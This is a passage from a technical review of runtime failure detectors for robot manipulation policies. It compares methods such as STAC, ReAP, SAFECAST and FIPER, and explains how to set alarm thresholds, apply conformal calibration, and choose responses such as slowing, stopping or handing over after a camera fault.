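| Earlier plans | New plans | Squared discrepancy |
|---|---|---|
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |
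| Half left, half right | All right | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |

The score stays at zero while both routes remain open, rises somewhat when the policy settles on one, and is highest when the policy reverses a firm decision.

Gu and colleagues tested STAC with ten plans per query. On new tasks, its AUROC was 0.85 for π0-FAST on LIBERO, the best of all the methods they tried, but 0.48 for π0 on LIBERO and 0.62 for π0 on SimplerEnv. The 0.85 fits how π0-FAST typically fails on LIBERO, where its actions become unstable and the arm moves out of view. On the real arm, a version that samples only one plan per query had an AUROC of 0.38 on new tasks, which is worse than guessing. In some of the real failures the arm stopped moving, and repeated plans to stay still are consistent with each other.

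Sampling is also slow. On an RTX 3090, an older graphics card, generating ten plans instead of one took π0 about 1.5 times as long and π0-FAST 2.2 times as long. STAC can't work with OpenVLA because it outputs one action at a time, so its plans never overlap.

*Sentinel*, the full system in the paper by Agia, Sinha and colleagues, adds a vision-language model that checks for progress on the task. STAC can catch erratic behaviour, while the progress check can catch a robot whose plans are consistent but wrong. Using both could help when a camera freezes. The policy then receives the same picture at every query, so its plans may agree closely even as the arm moves off course. The progress check receives that picture too, but it might detect that nothing is changing.

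Progress checks can also miss failures. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adapted RoboMeter, a large model that estimates progress from eight video frames, to detect failures on LIBERO. Its balanced accuracy (the unweighted accuracy used for FAIL-Detect) was 73.9% with OpenVLA and 83.1% with π0. It rated progress as fairly high in some failed rollouts. RoboMeter took 109 ms per check, far less than the several seconds per answer that general multimodal models needed in VIABench.

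### Forecasting the result of a proposed action

The methods so far score the present state or the plan. An action-conditioned predictor instead estimates what the scene will be like after the robot carries out the plan, and scores that predicted scene. *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (Liu, Dass and colleagues, 2024), an early example, simulated the policy's future in a learned model and used moments when a person had stepped in as examples of failure.

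ReAP, a newer system, combines a detector and a predictor. The detector uses only the current camera images. It passes them through DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, compresses the result into a short list of numbers, and uses that list to calculate a risk between 0 and 1. The predictor uses the same list and the proposed actions to estimate what the numbers will be after ten control steps (one for OpenVLA). The detector's final layer then calculates a future risk from this estimate. ReAP raises an alarm if either risk passes its own threshold.

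The training labels again come from the outcome of the whole rollout. Every image in a successful rollout has a target risk of 0. In a failed rollout, the target rises in a straight line from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This avoids labelling a normal-looking first image as a failure, but the rise is only a guess at when the trouble began.

Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with other monitors on two real robot arms controlled by the policy π0.5. The table shows each monitor's balanced accuracy and time per check. For monitors that need the policy's output, that time includes the 67 ms the policy takes to run.

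| Monitor | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking cubes | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 61.3% | 72.1% | 54.6% | 224 ms |
| Random network distillation | 66.4% | 72.1% | 69.5% | 83 ms |
| logpZO | 65.0% | 89.3% | 63.2% | 77 ms |
| FIPER | 51.3% | 75.9% | 80.0% | 225 ms |
| SAFE, running total | 68.8% | 89.2% | 68.1% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | 71.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 81 ms |

ReAP has the best or equal best result on every task, but some of the margins mean little because each task had only 40 test rollouts. At a success rate of 75%, about ten of the plate-stacking rollouts would be failures, so detecting one more would raise the balanced accuracy by about 5 percentage points. On that task, logpZO, a pure novelty score trained without failures, is within 1 point of ReAP. The alarms didn't affect the robot, so the test doesn't show whether stopping would have prevented any damage.

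Forecasting itself contributes less than one might expect. The researchers' main measure gives credit for early alarms:

½ × (average earliness of alarms in failed rollouts + share of successful rollouts without an alarm)

An alarm raised 20% of the way through a failed rollout has an earliness of 0.8, and a missed failure counts as 0. A monitor that always raises an alarm immediately and one that never raises an alarm both score 0.5. In simulation with OpenVLA, the detector alone scored 0.671, the predictor alone 0.683 and the two together 0.701. The differences were similarly small with three other policies.

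The predictor uses the proposed actions. Replacing them with actions from a different rollout of the same task lowered its score from 0.683 to 0.618. But ten steps is a short time, and the current image probably contains most of the evidence about what will happen next.

The detector takes about 10 ms and doesn't have to wait for the policy, so it can check new images while the arm is still executing an old action chunk. It could therefore respond if someone covers the lens between two queries, provided it had learned to treat a covered lens as a risk. It may not have learned this, because DINOv2 was the encoder whose embeddings hid most of the lens flare in the tests by Keser and colleagues, and ReAP's training included random colour changes, which should make it less sensitive to harmless lighting but perhaps also to harmful darkness.

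### OpenVLA with part of the image covered

In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested a failure predictor on degraded images. They ran a version of OpenVLA trained for LIBERO on five long tasks, with 20 rollouts per task, and changed only the image the policy received. The changes were covering part of the image with a black rectangle, shifting the image and filling the exposed edge with black (which they call camera jitter), and making the red, green and blue channels brighter or darker.

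The rectangle reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. Mahato and Ren then trained a *linear probe*, about the simplest predictor possible, on the policy's internal numbers during covered rollouts. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = *σ*(*w* · (*h* − *m*)/*s* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers from one layer of the policy, *m* and *s* are their usual averages and spreads, and *w* and *b* are learned.

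The labels mark individual steps, unlike those for SAFE and ReAP. In a failed rollout, the last 20 steps before the failure are positive examples, those more than 60 steps before it are negative, and training leaves out the steps in between. All steps of successful rollouts are negative. Automatic rules set the failure time, and nobody checked it by hand. The rules detect events such as the object falling or the gripper making too little progress towards its target in 25 steps.

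| Score | Image | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on layer 8 | Partly covered | 0.952 |
| Probe on layer 10 | Partly covered | 0.801 |
| Probe on layer 16 | Partly covered | 0.972 |
| Disagreement between actions | Partly covered | 0.496 |
| Probe on layer 16, not retrained | Shifted | 0.689 |

The disagreement score measures how much OpenVLA's actions vary across several slightly altered copies of the image. It did no better than guessing, while the probe on layer 16 seems almost perfect.

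However, this AUROC compares steps within failed rollouts, not failed rollouts with successful ones. It shows that the score tends to be higher in the last 15 steps before a failure than at other times, but not that the probe can predict which rollouts will fail. (Training used a window of 20 steps.) Even for steps, the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.352, because so few steps fall within the window that a small share of high-scoring steps outside it can outnumber them.

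OpenVLA had no failures in 100 rollouts with altered colours, so the probe had no failures to detect and its AUROC is undefined. With normal images and the same starting positions, OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 rollouts. The colour change is unlikely to have prevented all 43 failures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The runs may have differed in some other way, so the success rates may be unreliable.

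### Learning the black rectangle instead of the failure

The test rollouts used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training rollouts. OpenVLA normally selects its most likely action instead of sampling one, so the same input produces the same action. The seed, task, rollout number and time step determine the change made to each image. A covered test rollout may therefore be nearly a replay of a training rollout, with the same rectangle at the same moment. Mahato and Ren point out that keeping the two sets of recordings separate doesn't help if one recreates the other.

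In such a replay, a probe could score well by memorising what the scene looked like just before each failure. Some of their other results fit this explanation. The AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.815 when a warning made the robot pause, so that the rollout could no longer follow its old course, and to 0.740 when the robot repeated its previous action instead. But pausing also changes how failures develop, so memorisation may not be the only reason for the drop.

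A probe can also learn to recognise the fault instead of the failure. The success rates show how well this shortcut would work on a mixture of covered and normal rollouts:

| | Robot fails | Robot succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle in the image | 83 | 17 |
| Normal image | 43 | 57 |

A detector that recognised only the rectangle would raise an alarm in 83 of the 126 failures (66%) and 17 of the 74 successes (23%). Its AUROC would be about 0.71, although the detector would use no information about how the attempt is going. On a real robot, it would stop the arm for a harmless sticker at the edge of the lens and miss every failure that happened with a clear view.

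The presence of the rectangle can't explain the 0.972, because every image in that test had one. The rectangle's position might explain it, if the position changes from step to step and the test repeats the same positions. The lower result on shifted images, 0.689, also suggests that the probe learned something specific to its training fault. That result is still above chance, which Mahato and Ren take as evidence that the probe doesn't only detect the rectangle. But the shifted images have black edges, so a probe that responds to black areas might partly work on them too. The probe might also respond to general image quality or to how far the task has progressed.

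A better test would use new starting positions and seeds, and a type of fault absent from the probe's training data. Mahato and Ren also suggest comparing the probe with a monitor that uses only the images. If the image monitor did as well, reading the policy's internal numbers would add nothing. The test should also include many covered rollouts that succeed and uncovered ones that fail, so that the probe can't predict the outcome just by detecting the fault.

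### Why the probe still gives too many warnings

With normal images, the layer-16 probe gave an average of 3.32 warnings per rollout, and the probes on other layers gave more. Mahato and Ren had set the threshold so that 5% of the steps in these rollouts would exceed it. A warning started after two such steps in a row and lasted three steps, and no new warning could start for another five. The robot paused during each warning.

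The warnings were active only 2.63% of the time, but a robot that called for help at each one would interrupt someone about three times per task. The average rollout had 3.32 warnings of three steps each, or about 10 steps in total, so it must have lasted about 380 steps. Even a small error rate per step adds up over a rollout that long.

The figure is not a proper false alarm rate. The same rollouts were used to set the threshold and count the warnings, so new rollouts could produce more or fewer warnings. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, because OpenVLA often fails even with normal images. Still, the count shows that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.972 can be too disruptive to use.

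### SAFECAST: adding perturbed rollouts

One remedy is to show the predictor more varied conditions. In the August 2026 preprint *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues applied this idea to SAFE. They added objects to the scene or reworded the instruction, ran the policy again and labelled the new rollouts by their outcome. They used these rollouts to train the network, to set its threshold, or both, and tested the resulting predictors under stronger changes. The tests on a real Franka arm included new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and different starting positions.

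The main results use the *F1 score*, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The table gives the average over nine threshold settings.

| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Perturbed rollouts in training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
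| Perturbed rollouts for the threshold | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Both (SAFECAST) | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Perturbed rollouts improved every average, and using them for training helped more than using them to set the threshold. The largest gain was with π0 on the real arm, where SAFE's threshold was poorly suited to the original conditions. At a setting intended to allow false alarms in 10% of successful rollouts, SAFE's F1 was 0.17, which corresponds to detecting roughly one failure in ten. SAFECAST's F1 was 0.30, which corresponds to detecting roughly one in five.

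SAFECAST's average F1 of 0.54 with the real π0 is well below the 0.73 of a monitor that always predicts failure, and even its best setting reached only 0.67. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because F1 doesn't count successful rollouts that the monitor correctly leaves alone. If a share *q* of rollouts fail, a monitor that always predicts failure has a recall of 1 and a precision of *q*, so its F1 is 2*q*/(1 + *q*). A score of 0.73 therefore implies that about 58% of the rollouts failed. Such a monitor is useless despite its good F1, because it stops every rollout, but SAFECAST's lower score is still no sign of reliable detection. With π0-FAST, SAFECAST did beat the always-failure monitor, by 0.81 to 0.77.

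The training sets for the real arm were small. For π0, they contained 17 successful and 27 failed ordinary rollouts, plus 6 successful and 26 failed perturbed ones. Training the network on simulated rollouts and using real ones only to set the threshold raised the F1 to 0.52, from 0.48 with real data alone. The gain is modest, but simulated failures are easy to collect and don't damage equipment.

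The paper also reports a "ROC-AUC" that isn't comparable with the AUROC values elsewhere. Rajaprakash and colleagues measure the area under only the part of the curve that their threshold settings cover, so a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0 instead of 0.5. SAFECAST scores 0.38 with the real π0, compared with 0.26 for SAFE, but a score below 0.5 on this measure doesn't mean that a detector is worse than guessing.

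This measure can also give the worse monitor a higher score. Suppose two monitors detect 80% of failures at every setting, but the false-positive rate ranges from 0 to 20% for one and from 0 to 80% for the other. The areas are 0.16 and 0.64, so the monitor with more false alarms scores four times as high.

The tests mostly used extra objects and reworded instructions, so they provide little evidence about dirty or broken cameras. In a further simulated experiment, the researchers collected rollouts under dim, bright and near-dark lighting and with different table surfaces. Adding all of these to the training set generally gave worse results than using only the original extra objects and rewordings, although π0's ROC-AUC improved. The number of training updates stayed the same, so the network may have been trained too little on each condition. Adding dark or blurred rollouts to the training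 set may therefore not be enough to produce a monitor that predicts failures from darkness or blur, and engineers would have to test it on faults and rollouts that were not used in training.

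## Setting the alarm threshold: false alarms against missed hazards

A false-positive rate that seems low per frame can produce far too many false alarms per hour. A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of them, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Limiting false alarms to one per eight-hour shift would require a false-positive rate of 1 in 288,000 frames. If an engineer achieved that rate only by raising the threshold, the monitor would probably miss many real faults.

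### Waiting for several bad frames in a row

A *persistence filter* raises an alarm only after several suspicious frames in a row. Suppose it requires three, the camera runs at 10 frames a second, and each normal frame has a 0.01 chance of being wrongly flagged. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the monitor would raise about 0.04 false alarms an hour. Waiting for two more frames delays the alarm by 0.2 seconds.

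Real errors aren't independent, because glare that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next. Suppose that 1% of frames are still wrong overall, but 80% of wrong frames are followed by another. The 360 wrong frames an hour then come in 72 runs averaging five frames each. Of these runs, 64% (0.8 × 0.8) last at least three frames, so the filter lets through 46 false alarms an hour, over 1,000 times as many as in the calculation that assumed independent errors. An engineer should therefore measure how long false signals last on recorded video before choosing the length of the filter.

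*Robot Safety Monitoring using Programmable Light Curtains* (Ram, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety sensor around four factory robot arms. A moving sheet of laser light and a synchronised camera form an invisible curtain around each arm, and anything that crosses it shows up as a bright signal. Other sensors in the room sometimes cause false signals, which usually last two to four frames, so the system stops a robot only if a signal lasts more than four frames in a row.

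Waiting for the four extra frames takes 0.17 seconds with a fixed curtain, which runs at 24 frames per second, but at 7 frames per second, the rate of a curtain that follows the robot, it takes 0.57 seconds. A hand that passes through the moving curtain in half a second would appear in at most four frames, so the robot wouldn't stop. The paper's detection times, 42 and 143 milliseconds, each match a single frame interval, so they appear to leave out this wait. Ram and colleagues suggest stopping at every signal where safety matters more than output, even if some signals are interference.

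Persistence filters suit faults that last, such as dirt on a lens. For a fault that comes and goes, such as a loose cable, a rule like "three bad frames out of the last ten" works better, because a single good frame doesn't reset the count.

### Conformal calibration step by step

An engineer can also derive the threshold from rollouts that went well. *Conformal calibration* does this in four steps:

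1. Run the robot in its normal conditions and collect *M* successful rollouts that the monitor has not trained on.
2. Calculate the monitor's score throughout each rollout and keep only the highest value, the peak.
3. Sort the *M* peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the largest acceptable share of false alarms, *α*, and use the peak at position *k* = ⌈(*M* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the threshold. The brackets mean rounding up.

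With 19 rollouts and an *α* of 5%, *k* is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest peak. With 50 rollouts, *k* is 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, rounded up to 49, so the threshold is the second-highest peak.

If the next successful rollout comes from the same conditions as the other 19, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first and causing a false alarm. The formal condition is *exchangeability*, which means that any order of the rollouts is equally likely.

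Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, point out that successive readings from a robot depend on each other, so they aren't exchangeable, but whole rollouts may be. This is one reason to use a single peak per rollout. Using the peak also makes the limit apply to the whole rollout. A limit per step gives much weaker protection. The OpenVLA probe, for example, gave more than three warnings per ordinary rollout.

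The number of rollouts limits how low *α* can go. Since *k* can't be larger than *M*, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(*M* + 1). The last column assumes that a task takes one minute and the robot works without a break.

| Successful rollouts | Lowest guaranteed false-alarm rate | False alarms per hour, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% of rollouts | 5.5 |
| 19 | 5.0% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 1.2 |
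| 99 | 1.0% | 0.6 |
| 479 | 0.2% | 0.125 (one per eight-hour shift) |

To guarantee no more than one false alarm per shift, the engineer therefore has to record about a full shift of successful work first.

Leaving out the "+ 1" in the formula makes the threshold slightly too low. With 20 rollouts and an *α* of 10%, the ordinary 90% quantile is the 18th-lowest peak. A new successful rollout exceeds that peak with probability 3/21, or 14%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which presents a failure detector that tracks the objects in a scene, uses the ordinary quantile and therefore describes its false-alarm level as approximate.

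Even with the correct formula, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets, as Agia notes, and an engineer has just one, which may be an unlucky draw. With 19 rollouts and the highest peak as the threshold, the true false-alarm rate averages 5%, but there is a 14% chance (0.9¹⁹) that it is above 10%. Ward and colleagues reduce the effect of chance by averaging thresholds calculated from 32 random halves of their rollouts, although the simple ranking argument doesn't strictly apply to an average.

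### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not missed hazards. A monitor whose score is always zero would never raise an alarm, so it would meet any false-alarm limit while missing every hazard.

A test on surgical robots shows how much can go undetected. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitored robot arms that picked up a needle, put a ring over a post, pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a small tube. Their monitor learns from successful demonstrations how the image embedding should change over the next four steps, given recent images and commanded actions. It then scores how unlikely the actual change is. The researchers calibrated a separate threshold for each camera on 19 successful rollouts per task, with an *α* of 5%.

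In 80 new successful rollouts, the monitor raised no false alarms with the fixed camera and two with the wrist camera. In 320 failed rollouts, it detected 95.6% of the failures with the wrist camera but only 46.2% with the fixed camera, even though both thresholds had the same guarantee. The 95.6% comes from a single trained model. Over four training runs, the wrist camera's detection rate averaged 93.4% and its false-alarm rate 4.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points.

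The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. Ward and colleagues list several causes, including changes in the environment, different operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift. If an engineer calibrates a monitor in daylight and the robot works under lamps in the evening, every peak may be higher than before. FAIL-Detect, for example, raised many false alarms on unfamiliar starting conditions. Adding perturbed rollouts to the calibration set, as Rajaprakash and colleagues did, covers more conditions, but the guarantee still doesn't hold for changes outside that set.

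A lapse does little harm if the change is a fault, such as a knocked camera, because an alarm is then appropriate. It does more harm if the policy handles the change well. Engineers should therefore recalibrate after replacing a lamp, lens or camera mount, and after retraining the policy, which may change the scores computed from its embeddings and plans.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, set thresholds from 50 successful rollouts per group of LIBERO tasks and did not recalibrate them when the objects' position, appearance or setting changed. Random network distillation averaged 63% balanced accuracy in these tests. On a real arm that had to pick up a black cup instead of the usual green one, the same method reached 91%. The limit on false alarms in familiar conditions was 5% in both cases, so it did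 not predict how well the monitor would work after a change.

### FIPER: two signs of trouble

A detector can avoid false alarms on harmless changes by requiring a second sign of trouble. FIPER, the failure detector from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, needs no examples of failure and raises an alarm only when the image is unfamiliar and the policy's choice of action is also uncertain.

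FIPER checks for the first sign by applying random network distillation to the policy's own embedding. It checks for the second by sampling 30 to 256 plans at each query and calculating their *action-chunk entropy*. To do this, it divides the space around the gripper into small cells and calculates the share of plans that put the gripper in each cell at a given future step. It then calculates the entropy of these shares, as for a brightness histogram, and adds up the results for all steps in the chunk.

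Entropy can distinguish a policy that sees two good options from one that has no clear plan. In an invented one-dimensional example with cells 0.2 wide, the variance gives the opposite ranking:

| Planned gripper positions | Variance | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All at 2 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Half at −2, half at 2 | 4 | 1 bit |
| Spread evenly over eight cells from −0.8 to 0.8 | about 0.2 | 3 bits |

The second row could describe a robot that can pass a cup on either side, as in the STAC example, so that robot should get a lower score than the one in the third row.

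FIPER then adds up each score over a *sliding window* of recent queries. When the researchers used only the latest query, the monitor interrupted most successful rollouts. Adding up the scores over the whole rollout made the alarms come much later, mainly because failed rollouts last longer and so build up higher totals. Windows of 25 and 50 queries gave the best results. In two of the five tasks, rollouts never last longer than 38 and 22 queries, so the 50-query window is the same as a running total there.

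The researchers compared three kinds of threshold:

- A *constant* threshold comes from the peaks, as in the four steps above.
- A *conformal band* follows the average score at each moment of the task, plus a margin based on how far whole rollouts deviate from that average.
- A *time-varying* threshold uses the average and spread at each moment separately.

The first two come with a guarantee, but the third doesn't because a rollout can cross the threshold at any query. If the chance of crossing were 5% at each of 50 independent queries, 92% of successful rollouts would raise a false alarm. The true figure is lower because successive scores are similar.

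### How accurate FIPER is

The tests covered three simulated tasks (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object into place) and two real ones (shaping a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair under a table). To cause failures, the researchers changed the size or position of objects, or twisted the rope so that it bent differently. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Task | Test rollouts | FIPER | Entropy alone | Novelty alone | logpZO | STAC |
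|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 400 | 66% | 65% | 59% | 67% | 48% |
| Stacking | 800 | 73% | 73% | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Pushing a T | 300 | 71% | 71% | 55% | 55% | 71% |
| Rope (real) | 20 | 85% | 82% | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Chair (real) | 20 | 96% | 80% | 80% | 92% | 88% |
| Average | | 78% | 74% | 67% | 69% | 68% |

FIPER has the best average, but its lead over entropy alone comes almost entirely from the two real tasks, which had only 20 rollouts each. In the 1,500 simulated rollouts, adding the novelty score improved accuracy by at most one percentage point.

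The 78% is also somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same five tasks. This treats the methods equally, but an engineer with a new task can't choose settings that way. They averaged the results over ten values of *α* from 1% to 10%. On the real tasks, they calibrated on ten successful rollouts, which is enough to guarantee only the 10% setting. They also trained the novelty score on the calibration rollouts. The score is probably lower on rollouts it was trained on, which would make the threshold too low. They acknowledge that the guarantee strictly requires separate rollouts.

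### Requiring both scores or either one

FIPER uses an AND rule, which raises an alarm only when both of its scores are high. The researchers also tested an OR rule, which needs only one high score. The last two columns show what each rule's average rates would produce in 1,000 hypothetical rollouts, of which 20 fail.

| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successes left alone | Caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 980 |
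|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Constant | 59% | 87% | 12 | 127 |
| AND | Conformal band | 72% | 84% | 14 | 157 |
| AND | Time-varying | 91% | 65% | 18 | 343 |
| OR | Constant | 93% | 43% | 19 | 559 |
| OR | Conformal band | 98% | 18% | 20 | 804 |
| OR | Time-varying | 100% | 5% | 20 | 931 |

FIPER's main results use the AND rule with time-varying thresholds. This combination catches about 18 of the 20 failures, but 19 of every 20 alarms are false. The OR rule with conformal bands catches one or two more failures but raises 461 more false alarms.

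The false-alarm rates are far above the intended ones. The ten settings of *α* average 5.5%, so the AND rule with a constant threshold should interrupt at most 5.5% of successful rollouts in familiar conditions, but it interrupted 13% of the successful rollouts in the test. For the OR rule, the limits of the two scores add up to 11%, but the measured rates were 57% and 82%. The researchers attribute this mainly to the unfamiliar conditions in the test. Objects or targets were changed in 1,050 of the 1,500 simulated rollouts and in all 40 real ones. A robot that mostly works in familiar conditions should therefore have fewer false alarms than the table shows.

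False-alarm limits also add up when any one of several checks can stop the robot. With four checks that each have a 5% limit, up to 20% of successful rollouts may raise a false alarm. To keep the total within 5%, each check would need a limit of 1.25%, which takes at least 79 calibration rollouts. If the robot stops only when every check raises an alarm (an AND rule), the total can't exceed the lowest individual limit.

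An OR rule can keep false alarms rare if each of its detectors seldom raises them. When Huang and colleagues raised an alarm if either camera's score was high, they detected 96.2% of failures with false alarms in 2.5% of successes, about the same as with the wrist camera alone. Requiring both scores to be high removed the false alarms but cut the detection rate to 45.6%.

### Why an AND rule can miss camera faults

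FIPER's tests didn't include degraded images, but Huang and colleagues tested versions of both its scores on two kinds of degraded input. In 40 rollouts, they added artificial blood droplets and blur to both cameras' images. The novelty score on the wrist camera detected 28 of these failures, while the entropy score detected only 6. An alarm that required both scores to exceed these thresholds could therefore have detected at most 6. In ten other rollouts, they froze the video, so every image stayed familiar, and neither score detected any failures.

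Huang and colleagues' own monitor detected nine of the ten freezes with the wrist camera and all ten with the fixed one. When they removed the commanded actions from its input, it detected only two with either camera. They add that simple dedicated checks may be enough for this kind of fault.

Clear evidence of a camera fault, such as an old timestamp or an almost black image, should be able to trigger an alarm by itself. An AND rule, which raises an alarm only when all its conditions are met, is more suitable for ambiguous scores, such as novelty, that often rise when nothing is wrong.

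### Choosing a threshold by cost

Once the error rates are known, the choice depends on what each error costs:

total cost = missed failures × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false stop

Suppose each false stop takes two minutes of a worker's time. The table shows the total worker time for the same 1,000 rollouts if recovering from a missed failure takes 20 minutes (refolding a pile of towels, for example) or eight hours (repairing a gripper). It assumes that every alarm before a failure prevents the damage.

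| Monitor | A miss costs 20 minutes | A miss costs 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 hours | 160 hours |
| AND, constant | 7.0 hours | 70 hours |
| AND, conformal band | 7.1 hours | 50 hours |
| AND, time-varying | 12.0 hours | 26 hours |
| OR, conformal band | 26.9 hours | 30 hours |

If failures are minor, it is best to have no monitor. For more serious failures, the time-varying AND rule works best, unless a miss is more than about 330 times as bad as a false stop, in which case the OR rule is better. FIPER similarly considers extra false alarms acceptable in surgical assistance or assembly work alongside people, but a problem in logistics, where a misplaced object is often harmless and a person has to check every alarm.

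This calculation is unsuitable when a miss could injure someone. The only rule in the table that catches every failure also interrupts 95% of successful rollouts, so the robot would get little work done. Where there is a risk of injury, people need protection that doesn't depend on the monitor, such as a fence or a limit on the robot's force.

A robot that can slow down as well as stop can use two thresholds. Slowing down delays the work less than stopping, so it can have the more sensitive threshold. For example, the robot could slow down when either FIPER score exceeds its constant threshold and stop when both do. In the 1,000 rollouts, it would slow down unnecessarily 559 times and stop unnecessarily 127 times. If each slowdown adds five seconds, the slowdowns would add 47 minutes in total, compared with more than four hours for the stops. Slowing down would also start earlier, since the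 OR rule detected failures after 20% of the maximum task time on average and the AND rule after 45%. The researchers didn't test this combination, and a robot that works slowly in more than half of its successful rollouts may still be too slow for a factory.

Frequent false alarms may also lead operators to ignore the monitor or switch it off. Agia argues for limiting the false-alarm rate because a system with frequent false alarms is impractical to use. People would probably lose trust in a monitor when 19 out of 20 alarms are false. The tests of robot monitors described so far measured scores and rollouts, not how operators behave after weeks of alarms, so they can't show how frequent false alarms must be before operators lose trust.

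### Testing on faults that played no part in the tuning

An engineer who adjusts a threshold until it works on a set of recordings learns little from its results on those recordings. Huang and colleagues report results for thresholds chosen after testing, picking the one that performed best while raising false alarms in no more than 5% of the successful test runs. On the wrist camera, logpZO's detection rate was 73.1% with a threshold chosen this way and 61.9% with the threshold set in advance. Part of the difference comes from allowing more false alarms, but nobody can choose a threshold this way before the robot starts work.

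In the test with the cups, Lee and Har's own monitor made small random changes to the policy's weights and measured how much the resulting plans disagreed. They used 20 successful rollouts with the green cup to set the threshold and another 30, including ten failures, to choose the size of the random changes. They then tested the monitor on 50 rollouts with the black cup, which they had not used for either choice, and its balanced accuracy was 82.5%.

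The separate tuning set proved useful because the best size for the random changes was 0.6 in simulation but 0.1 on the real arm. On the real arm, the AUROC had already fallen to 0.40 at a size of 0.3, which is worse than guessing, so a monitor that used the setting from simulation would probably have been useless.

As with the OpenVLA probe, engineers should keep whole types of camera fault out of the tuning and save them for the test. If they set the thresholds with blurred and darkened images, they could test with tape on the lens, a greasy fingerprint and a frozen feed. The test should also include harmless changes, such as a new tablecloth, and many hours of ordinary work, to measure false alarms per hour.

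The test needs many examples of each fault. A monitor that misses a quarter of all freezes would still catch all ten in a test of ten about 6% of the time, so a perfect result like the one for the fixed camera is weaker evidence than it looks. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 5% of the faults of one type, an engineer would have to test it on 59 of them without a miss.

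## Pausing, slowing down, stopping or handing over

After an alarm, the robot needs a response that removes the danger without creating a new one. It can stop or continue more cautiously, and in some situations a sudden stop is more dangerous than a few more seconds of movement. The response must also work without the camera that caused the alarm, so it has to rely on parts that don't need an image, such as joint sensors and brakes.

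### From another image to a power cut

| Response | Fault it suits | What must work without the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Take another image | One corrupted or missing frame | A clock that limits the wait |
| Slow down | Motion blur, an ambiguous score | Joint sensors and speed control |
| Execute fewer actions per chunk | Actions that drift off course | Joint sensors, but the policy still needs usable images |
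| Hold position | A frozen feed, a short blackout | Motors, joint sensors and brakes |
| Retreat along the known path | A lost camera while the arm is inside a shelf | Stored joint angles and contact detection |
| Controlled stop, then power off | A lens that stays blocked | Motors, joint sensors and brakes |
| Immediate power cut | A robot that ignores the command to stop | Brakes that engage without power |
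| Handover | Dirt or a scene that the robot can't deal with | An alert, and another view of the scene |

A 30 Hz camera can take another image in about 33 ms, so retrying is worth doing first. The robot needs a limit on the number of attempts, because the policy is acting on an old image in the meantime.

Slowing down can fix motion blur, which is proportional to speed. It also makes a collision less harmful, because an arm moving at half the speed has a quarter of the kinetic energy. But it doesn't clean a greasy lens, and if the camera feed is frozen, the arm still goes to the wrong place but takes longer to get there.

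Executing fewer actions from each chunk lets the policy correct itself more often. At 20 actions a second, executing two actions per chunk instead of ten shortens the interval between queries from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. In the tests by Seligmann and colleagues, π0.5 was fast enough for this, but X-VLA took longer than 0.1 seconds per query, so the arm would have to pause between chunks. More frequent replanning helped against action drift in ActFovea's tests but reduced the success rate when images were late or partly covered. It also changes how much successive plans overlap, so a monitor that compares them would probably need a separate threshold for the shorter interval.

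The arm retreats by replaying its last few seconds of joint angles in reverse, which requires no camera image. That path was clear a moment ago, but a person may have since stepped into it, or the gripper may have closed on something fixed, such as a drawer handle. The arm should therefore retreat slowly and stop if it meets unexpected resistance.

The type of alarm can help determine the response. Seligmann and colleagues found that their check on successive plans worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. Their distance score was better at detecting a policy that kept repeating the same attempt or fell back on default actions. Jerky movements call for a stop. A policy stuck in a loop may not be dangerous, so the arm could retreat, try once more and then ask for help.

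The monitor itself can also crash. If it sends a signal only when something is wrong, the robot's controller cannot tell a crashed monitor from one that has found no problem. It is safer for the monitor to confirm several times a second that the images are acceptable, and for the controller to stop the arm when a confirmation does not arrive.

### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The lowest number is the most abrupt.

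| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power afterwards | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|
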